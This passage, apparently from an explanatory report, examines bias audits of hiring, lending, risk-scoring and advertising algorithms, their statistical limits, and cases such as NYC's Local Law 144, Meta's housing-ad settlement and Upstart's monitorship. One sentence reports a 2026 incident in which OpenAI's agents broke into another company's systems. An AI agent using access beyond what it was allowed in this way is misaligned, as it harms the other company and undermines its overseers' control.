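The published ratio of 0.91 passes the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.36. A ratio of 0.45 would be a severe disparity against Black applicants, while 1.36 would mean that White applicants were the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.73.

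The method keeps the White selection rate at 55%, so these values are not quite the most extreme possible. If there were 100 known White applicants, and the applicants of unknown race were 80 rejected Black people and 20 selected White people, the ratio would be 0.44.

When Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with unknown demographics probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

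Under the second assumption, if 20% of the known applicants are Black, then 20 of the 100 unknown applicants are too. The Black selection rate is then between 50 ÷ 120 and 70 ÷ 120, which gives a ratio between 0.76 and 1.06. This range is much narrower, but it still includes values below the threshold.

The researchers gave more prominence to the 70% figure because it relies on fewer assumptions about who the unknown applicants are. They also read earlier research as suggesting that people whose data are missing are unlikely to have the same demographic mix as everyone else. But neither 70% nor 28% estimates how many tools have adverse impact. A lower bound assumes that the tool rejected every unknown member of the group, which would be unusual. Both figures also include ratios that were already below 0.8 in the published audits, and ratios for very small groups, where a few missing records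 can make almost any ratio possible.

Auditors could narrow the range without learning anyone's race by counting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which its records should show. Suppose it selected 50 of the 100 in the example. The Black selection rate is lowest, at 50 ÷ 150, if the 50 rejected applicants are Black and the 50 selected ones are not. It is highest, at 100 ÷ 150, in the reverse case. With the White rate still held at 55%, the range for the ratio shrinks from 0.45–1.36 to 0.61–1.21. For unknown applicants, the city requires employers to publish only the number. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws also require their selection rates.

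### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a report on DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations.

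Those 17 possible breaches may involve fewer than 17 companies. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carried out many of the HireVue audits, so they have a commercial interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

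The city chose the 32 companies it reviewed from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Its review could therefore find faults in posted audits, but not employers that used a covered tool and posted no audit.

DCWP relied on complaints to find such employers, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. DCWP also asks people to name the tool in their complaint, which an applicant who never received a notice probably could not do.

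A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the agency's commissioner, told the City Council that it had not received many complaints. She added that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that, when the law passed, it had received no new resources to fill that gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first".

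Sources disagreed on whether the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) could act without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it.

In its response, the agency said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

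### Enforcement and rules in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become DCWP's commissioner. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reported in November that the agency had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

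These changes make stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but they don't show that employers now comply. The agency's early priorities under Levine also include pricing and subscription cancellations, which leave its investigators less time for hiring tools.

The audit requirements appear unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to a single rule and mentioned no amendment. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of automated tools, but the study concerns the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. It has no deadline, although the city must report the findings within three months of finishing it.

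## What a well-conducted bias audit can still miss

Many faults in New York's published audits have obvious fixes, such as naming the job and using data from real applicants. Other limits remain even when an auditor is honest and competent and has good records. Further problems arise when the company under audit chooses the data, the model version or the auditor.

### Fairness measures that conflict

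The best-known dispute over fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was booked into jail for a new offence within two years. The table uses counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats medium and high scores as "higher risk".

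| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (the *base rate*) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk (*precision*) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, responded that the tool's precision was similar for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants scored as higher risk reoffended at roughly the same rate. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a published rejoinder, also argued that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

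Both sides could be right about the numbers, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. If *p* is the base rate and the true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, then

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

Suppose precision and the true positive rate are both 60% in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 50% and 30%. The false positive rates are

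1.00 × 0.67 × 0.60 = 40%

0.43 × 0.67 × 0.60 = 17%

In the first group, the tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who don't. In the second, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 who reoffend and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who don't. Precision is 60% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 40% in the first and 17% in the second. A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% and keep precision at 60%, but the tool would then catch only 26% of that group's reoffenders.

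The same arithmetic explains much of the COMPAS result. If the score's precision and true positive rate for White defendants had matched those for Black defendants, the White false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. Among people given a 30% risk, for example, 30% in each group should reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies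 to judges who estimate risk without software.

The theorems show that some imbalance was unavoidable, but they don't show that courts should accept the imbalance COMPAS produced. The base rates are also doubtful because they count jail bookings, which depend partly on whom the police arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a data-processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects precision but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

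The usual remedy is to choose a measure that suits the decision. False positives deserve the most weight when a high score leads to detention, but missing someone may be worse when it leads to a place on a support programme. Whichever measure is chosen, the tool will fail some other reasonable one, and the people whom that other measure would protect have grounds to object.

### Race inferred from names and addresses

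Lenders generally may not record race for loans other than mortgages, so auditors estimate it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on the racial mix of each surname with data on where each racial group lives:

P(race given surname and area) = P(race given surname) × P(area given race) ÷ the sum of this product over all races

For example, an applicant may have a surname whose holders are half Black and half White, and live in an area that is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each race gives a ratio of 4 to 1, so the applicant has an 80% probability of being Black. The auditor can then label the applicant Black, or count the applicant as 0.8 Black and 0.2 White.

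Inferring people's group from where they live can badly exaggerate a gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns all residents to their neighbourhood's majority group finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

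Counting fractions of people gives the correct 40 points here only because the lender treats neighbours alike. If the lender favoured White applicants over their Black neighbours, this method would understate the gap, because it would attribute part of each Black applicant's rejection to the White group. An auditor would therefore miss some of the disparate treatment they most want to find.

In real data too, using inferred race can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of the method that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black, but it labelled 32% of all Black voters White. Black voters' average car insurance premium was $2.66 a month higher than White voters'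 by reported race, and $3.42 higher by inferred race. The gap between Hispanic and White voters was $3.55 by reported race and slightly smaller, $3.32, by inferred race.

Xin and colleagues did not have the voters' own premiums, so they gave each voter the average for people of the same age group and gender in the same zip code. Location therefore influenced both the inferred race and the premium. The error might be different with individual premiums. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites data on small-business loans in which the approval gap was 2.3 points when researchers estimated race from images and 1.4 points when they used surnames and addresses.

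The errors can also differ by gender. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that a woman who takes the surname of a husband of another race becomes harder to classify correctly. This biases the measured gap if such women have different outcomes from other women of their race.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that names and addresses alone are generally not enough to determine the true disparity, and recommends reporting a range. That range may be too wide to show whether a lender has a problem. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) offers a correction that gives a single estimate. It assumes that surnames have no effect on the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics, which would be false for a model whose output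 depends on surnames themselves. Asking people their race is better where the law allows it, though many do not answer.

### Groups too small to test

*Statistical power* is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose a tool's long-run selection rates are 50% for White applicants and 40% for Black applicants. With 100 applicants from each group, the significance test described at the start would detect the difference only about 29% of the time. Raising that chance to 80%, a common target, takes about 390 applicants per group. If the gap is five points instead of ten, reaching 80% takes about 1,570 per group.

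When a group is below a certain size, no disparity an audit finds for it can be statistically significant. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a four-person group by chance one time in 16 (6.25%), which is too often to be significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes.

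Estimating error rates usually takes even more data, because only some members of each group count towards them. For instance, only people who reoffend can be false negatives. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents an auditing method for clinical risk models, reports that in simulations with 8,000 patients per group, a test detected a five-point gap in error rates 73% of the time. The median subgroup in the actual benchmark had only 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

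A finding of "no significant disparity" in a group of 30 people is weak evidence that no disparity exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such groups unresolved and reporting their size, the raw gap and the smallest gap the test could have detected. In its simulations, statistical tests detected the same planted gap in about 9% of runs for a subgroup of five people and 95% for a subgroup of 120.

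More data would help measure disparities affecting small groups, but a small employer might need years to collect it, and applicants could be losing out on jobs in the meantime. Combining small groups gives a quicker answer but can hide a disparity that affects only one of them. Auditors can instead examine how the tool works, including which variables it uses and how they relate to race. This can reveal a likely cause of harm but doesn't measure how much harm occurs.

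### Equal selection rates from a tool that does not work

A useless tool can pass a bias audit, because even a coin flip selects every racial group at the same rate. *Fairness Is Not Enough* raises this problem for résumé screening, where a model may appear unbiased because it cannot judge qualifications.

A tool can also select two groups at the same rate but be accurate for only one of them. Suppose 50 of 100 White applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants are qualified, and the tool advances 50 from each group. It identifies 45 of the qualified White applicants but chooses Black applicants at random, so it advances only about 25 of the qualified ones. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet the tool rejects about half of the qualified Black applicants and only a tenth of the qualified White ones. The employer will also find that many of the Black applicants it interviews are unsuitable, and may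 mistake the tool's error for a difference between the groups.

The remedy is to run a validation study, which checks whether scores predict job performance and whether they do so equally well for each group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) says such a study should use later job-relevant outcomes, because agreement with recruiters may only show that the tool copies them. It cites the main professional body for workplace psychologists, which wants AI assessments to meet the same standards as traditional tests.

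Validation is slow and expensive because an employer has to wait to see how people perform. Few employers hire enough people from each racial group for a single job to compare how well the scores predict performance across groups. As described earlier, performance ratings can also be biased, and there are no results for rejected applicants.

### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Auditors usually examine a tool's recommendations, but a recruiter often makes the final choice. Human review would limit the harm from a biased tool if recruiters noticed the bias and corrected it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this. The study recruited people online to screen applicants for 16 occupations, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of the participants.

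Each participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates, all with men's names. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. The researchers discarded decisions that included him, so every remaining choice had two candidates from one group and one from the other. Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations designed to be balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

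| Recommendations | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants chose two White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely in favour of White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. The 90% figure can be misread because even these participants had to choose one candidate from the other group. It implies that they selected about 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58.

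Distrusting the advice did little to stop participants from following it. When the advice was severely biased against White candidates, participants who called it poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose two White candidates for high-status jobs.

The experiment probably exaggerates how readily recruiters would follow a tool. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, their decisions had no consequences, and choosing between equally good candidates made the tool's advice easy to accept. But closely matched candidates are common when hundreds of people apply. The result also fits the health-care study, in which doctors barely changed the racial mix that the algorithm produced.

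In a test of one possible remedy, participants who took an implicit association test before screening made stereotyped choices up to 13 percentage points less often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Brookings argues in a commentary on the experiment that rules requiring a human in the loop do not address the problem. New York's exemption for tools that count for less than a recruiter's judgement has the same weakness, because the recruiter may already have seen the tool's score.

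An auditor could measure how much the tool influences recruiters' final decisions by comparing decisions made with and without its recommendations. The employer would have to withhold the recommendations for some applicants, preferably at random, and give up some of the expected time savings.

### Choosing a model or test that passes

Before an audit, a company can search for a model that will pass. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate but have different racial disparities. Searching among them is a good way to find a less discriminatory alternative, but it can also find a model that looks fair on one test by luck, as may have happened at pymetrics. If each of ten independent models has a 20% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 89%.

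A company can test a model several times and report only the result that looks fairest. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this *D-Hacking*, after "p-hacking", in which researchers repeat an analysis until something is significant. They trained four types of model on mortgage data from the Boston area to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women. One type had an average gap of 20.1 percentage points across ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets, about twice that of the other types. On its best division the gap was only 6.7 points, and it looked like the fairest of the four.

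An audit's result also depends on the population tested. In another experiment, the same type of model had a gap of 8.7 points in the county that includes Boston and 30.6 points in a more rural area nearby. A company can also choose a favourable threshold. For example, testing the old British police algorithm only at its strictest threshold would have missed the racial gap in false matches at lower thresholds.

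Repeating the test on many divisions of the data and reporting the spread of results takes little extra work. Black and colleagues also suggest that companies register their tests in advance and record every analysis they run. This is harder to enforce, because a company can explore the data privately before registering anything. A regulator could instead test models on data that developers have never seen. It would have to collect realistic data and keep replacing it, since developers can gradually tune their models even to a hidden test.

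### What an outside auditor needs to see

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. *Black-box* access lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's internal numbers, and *outside-the-box* access covers code, documents, data and the company's own test results.

For some audits, more queries help more than access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained programs to audit 1,650 small models. When the programs estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, allowing more queries generally reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the models' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. The outputs already contain the information needed to compare averages.

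That assumes the outputs are genuine. In a second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess which were false, no matter how many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw scores and internal calculations improved detection. These were simple models with five inputs each, so the figures may not carry over to commercial systems. The advantage of seeing more than the answers should still apply, because a company can replace a single answer more easily than all the calculations behind it.

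Companies have legitimate reasons to refuse auditors access, such as protecting trade secrets and applicants' privacy. They can also use that control to limit what an auditor finds. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The incident had nothing to do with race, but an employer or vendor could impose similar terms on a bias audit.

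*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and freedom for auditors to choose their own measures. It also suggests finding ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Someone else would then have to pay, whether through public funds or a levy on the industry.

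## Whether audits, lawsuits and regulation have reduced disparities

Gaps in error rates between groups shrank in several face-analysis products after researchers publicly named the companies that sold them. A lawsuit led Meta to build a system that reduces racial skew in who sees housing ads. But no study has shown that an audit, lawsuit or AI law led to more Black people getting jobs, homes or loans, and in most cases nobody has published the data needed to tell.

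### What would show an effect

To show that an intervention reduced a disparity, researchers need to measure the same outcome before and after it, both where it applied and in a similar place where it did not:

effect = change where it applied − change in the comparison group

Suppose a city starts requiring bias audits, and the gap between White and Black selection rates at its employers falls from 10 percentage points to 6. If the gap at similar employers outside the city falls from 10 points to 7 over the same period, the law accounts for only about 1 point of the 4-point drop. This assumes that the gap would have changed equally in both places without the law.

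None of the known cases fully meets this standard. The table lists them from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Intervention | Measured before | Measured after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's settlement over housing advertisements | Not with the same advertisements | Yes | Identical advertisements without the required system |
| Publication of *Gender Shades* | Yes | Yes | Two unnamed companies, tested only afterwards |
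| Monitoring of the lender Upstart | Early in the monitoring | For about a year | None |
| Massachusetts settlement with the lender Earnest | No published figures | No published figures | None |
| New York City's audit law | No | Only in published audits | None |

### The companies that Gender Shades named

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports an August 2018 retest of the gender classifiers from the three companies named in *Gender Shades*, using the same photographs. It also reports tests of classifiers from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first study. The table shows the percentage-point gap in error rates between the groups that each product classified worst and best.

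| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their overall error rates fell to between about 0.5% and 4.4%, compared with 6.6% for Kairos and 8.7% for Amazon. Most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women, and error rates for lighter-skinned men barely changed.

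The named companies might have released better versions anyway, because face-analysis software was improving in general. The results for Amazon and Kairos count against this explanation, because their gaps in 2018 were still about as large as those of the named companies in 2017. But nobody knows how large Amazon's and Kairos's gaps were in 2017. If Amazon's had been 50 points, for example, it would have narrowed by about as much as IBM's did.

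The unnamed companies differed from the named ones in other ways. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. Kairos was much smaller than IBM or Microsoft, so it may have had less money for new training data. Kairos's large gap still suggests that knowing about the problem was not enough to fix it quickly.

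Another possibility is that the named companies tuned their products to the test. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but the original study gave enough information to recreate the set. *Saving Face* (2020) makes this explanation less likely because it used different photographs and found gaps of only 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which by then had also faced a public audit and released a new version. Clarifai, which had not been through the same process, had a gap of 19.1 points.

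Amazon's software improved after outsiders audited it, which strengthens the case that publicly naming companies prompts them to improve. No law required any of these changes, so publicity and competition are the most likely reasons for them. But *Saving Face* also found large disparities in other tasks that the audited companies' software performed, so the companies may have fixed only what outsiders had tested.

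A company's own figures can also make an improvement look larger than it is. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a similar test, but the rate in the retest was 16.97%. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99%.

IBM has since stopped making face recognition and analysis software, and Microsoft decided to retire its gender classification feature, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

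### How Meta's settlement changed housing advertisements

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Meta's software decides which of those people see it. In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran pairs of advertisements to isolate the software's role. They found the software could skew an audience by race and gender even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral.

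The US Justice Department sued Meta over its housing advertisements and settled in June 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters (2022), but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also had to stop using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing advertisements and build a Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

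The system tracks *impressions*, the number of times an advertisement appears on users' screens. It compares each racial group's share of an advertisement's impressions with the group's share of all advertising impressions that eligible users received in the previous 30 days. The settlement defines the *variance* as half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × sum of |eligible share − delivered share| over all groups

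Suppose the users eligible to see an advertisement for a flat are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% White and 10% other, but its impressions go 5% to Black users, 20% to Hispanic users, 65% to White users and 10% to others. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ½ × (15 + 0 + 15 + 0), or 15%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 15% of the impressions from White to Black users. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes, with the errors described earlier.

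Advertisements compete for each impression in an auction that ranks them by

total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

Meta usually sets the bids on the advertiser's behalf. If an advertisement's audience is skewed, the Variance Reduction System raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer to bring each group's share of the people who see the advertisement closer to its share of the people eligible to see it. The system does not receive the race of individual users.

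The settlement requires at least 81% of housing advertisements with 1,000 or more impressions to have a racial variance of 10% or less. Meta pays a reviewer, whom the Justice Department must approve, to check the calculations using data that Meta supplies.

### What an outside test of Meta's system found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one in each pair as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. The advertisements promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn from North Carolina voter records and balanced by race and gender.

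Of the 36 pairs, 18 measured racial variance, which was above 10% in all of them without the system. With the system, it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The other 18 pairs measured gender variance, which was already below 5% in 15 of them without the system.

This is good evidence that the system makes delivery more even, but the test probably overstates how well it works. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of advertisements with the system on, which likely made those advertisements look close to the target. The test also used no actual housing advertisements, because Meta requires advertisers to label them as housing, and the researchers then could not run them without the system.

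The system made delivery more even, but advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. For the hair product, whose audience would otherwise have been disproportionately Black and female, both groups saw less of the advertisement in four of six pairs. Imana and colleagues call this *levelling down*. For example, an advertisement that had reached 600 Black and 400 White users might now reach 380 of each.

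The settlement allows this because it sets no minimum for how many people an advertisement must reach. It also counts impressions instead of people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no gender variance.

Small and large advertisements also count equally toward the 81% target. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

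These drawbacks may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits an advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

### Whether the legal duty mattered

Meta voluntarily extended the Variance Reduction System to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement does not cover, so its efforts with and without a legal duty can be compared. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, 43–44% of the users who saw it were Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any label.

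The variance stayed above 10% in both voluntary categories, which suggests that the legal targets made a difference. This comparison used only one advertisement with three audiences, so it cannot show how the system performs on job and credit advertisements in general. Meta may also have had technical reasons for using different settings.

Court oversight of the settlement was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the parties extended it, any continued use of the system for housing is now voluntary too. Measuring whether housing delivery becomes more skewed after oversight ends would further test the effect of the legal duty, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

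### Searching for a less discriminatory model at Upstart

The online platform Upstart uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for its partner lenders. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center argued that Upstart's use of education data led to higher prices for people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020, the two sides and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to monitor the company's model.

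Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' income instead, and adjusted the figures so that colleges where one racial group made up at least 80% of students had the same average income as other colleges.

The monitor found no evidence that any single variable in the model was a close proxy for race. But in both early 2021 and early 2022, the impact ratio for Black applicants' loan approvals was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for a further search. The exact ratios are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the gap narrowed.

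Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) explains how the monitor searched for a less discriminatory alternative:

1. Train many versions of the model, each with a different combination of variables or different training settings.
2. Measure each version's prediction error and its impact ratios.
3. Reject versions that create a significant new disparity for another group, make an existing one worse, or predict risk much less accurately for one group than before.
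4. From the remaining versions with acceptable accuracy, choose the one that most reduces the disparity.

The monitor kept the same prediction target, unlike the researchers who corrected the health-care algorithm. It focused on two alternatives, Model 2 and Model 4, which the table compares with Upstart's existing model. The error is in points on a confidential scale.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
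| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved, apparently still below 0.90 | At least 0.90 |
| Change in accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so both alternative models would have increased its direct revenue, while its partner lenders would have expected lower profits. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, but the monitor found that this model overpredicted defaults, so the actual drop in profits might be smaller. Model 2 was also about as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default.

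The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, and neither alternative was ever used to decide an application.

### How much accuracy a lender should give up

The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how accurate an alternative model had to be. The monitor based its standard on the uncertainty in the existing model's performance. When Upstart tested that model on several portions of its data, the average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor therefore treated any alternative within 10 points of the existing model as able to serve the same business purpose, which included Model 2 and excluded Model 4.

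Upstart wanted to compare the models directly on the same portions of data. An invented example shows why the two methods can disagree:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| Alternative | 84 | 94 | 104 | 114 | 124 | 104 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the alternative falls within the monitor's range. But the alternative is worse by 4 points in every test, and Upstart's method would detect that consistent difference.

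Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, but it does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter to a lender. In one of the monitor's tests, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests small differences may not last, although the monitor used a simplified model and drew on later data to choose which variables to remove.

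Requiring an alternative to match the existing model's accuracy exactly would rule out most candidates, because developers have already optimised for accuracy. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that lenders following such a rule would rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model. Upstart said its stricter standard could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

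Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including testing for disparate impact before every model update. These changes improved its procedures, but the public reports do not show whether approvals for Black applicants rose. The legal reason to search for less discriminatory models has since weakened, because the federal credit regulator no longer recognises disparate impact.

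### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

States can still enforce their own laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with the student loan company Earnest for $2.5 million. According to the attorney general's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be refused or offered worse terms.

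Earnest agreed to stop using that variable and a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. It must also keep written policies on its use of AI and report regularly to the state.

Dropping the default rate removes one source of disparity, but other variables may carry some of the same information. The state's announcement doesn't give approval rates or loan terms by race before or after the change, so the effect on borrowers is unknown. Earnest's compliance reports could help show the effect if they include those figures and the state publishes them.

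### Whether AI laws have changed who is hired

No published study appears to have estimated how New York City's Local Law 144, or any other AI law, has affected who is hired, approved for a loan or offered other services. Some laws, such as Illinois's, are too recent to evaluate, and the EU's requirements for hiring and credit systems have not taken effect.

Local Law 144 has been in effect long enough to study, but it did not require employers to publish selection rates from before it took effect. Any changes in the audits published since then could be due to changes in which employers choose to publish.

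The lack of a study is not evidence that the law had no effect. That would take a precise estimate close to zero. If researchers found that the law changed the racial gap in selection rates by between −0.5 and +0.5 percentage points, they could rule out a large benefit. A range of −10 to +10 points would be too wide to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

The average effect across the city may well be small, because so few employers have posted audits. Suppose an audit reduces an employer's racial gap by 4 points, but only one employer in twenty has an audit. If the employers are of equal size, the average gap falls by 0.2 points, and detecting that change could take millions of applications. In that case, the audits would have worked where employers carried them out, but the law would have reached few employers.

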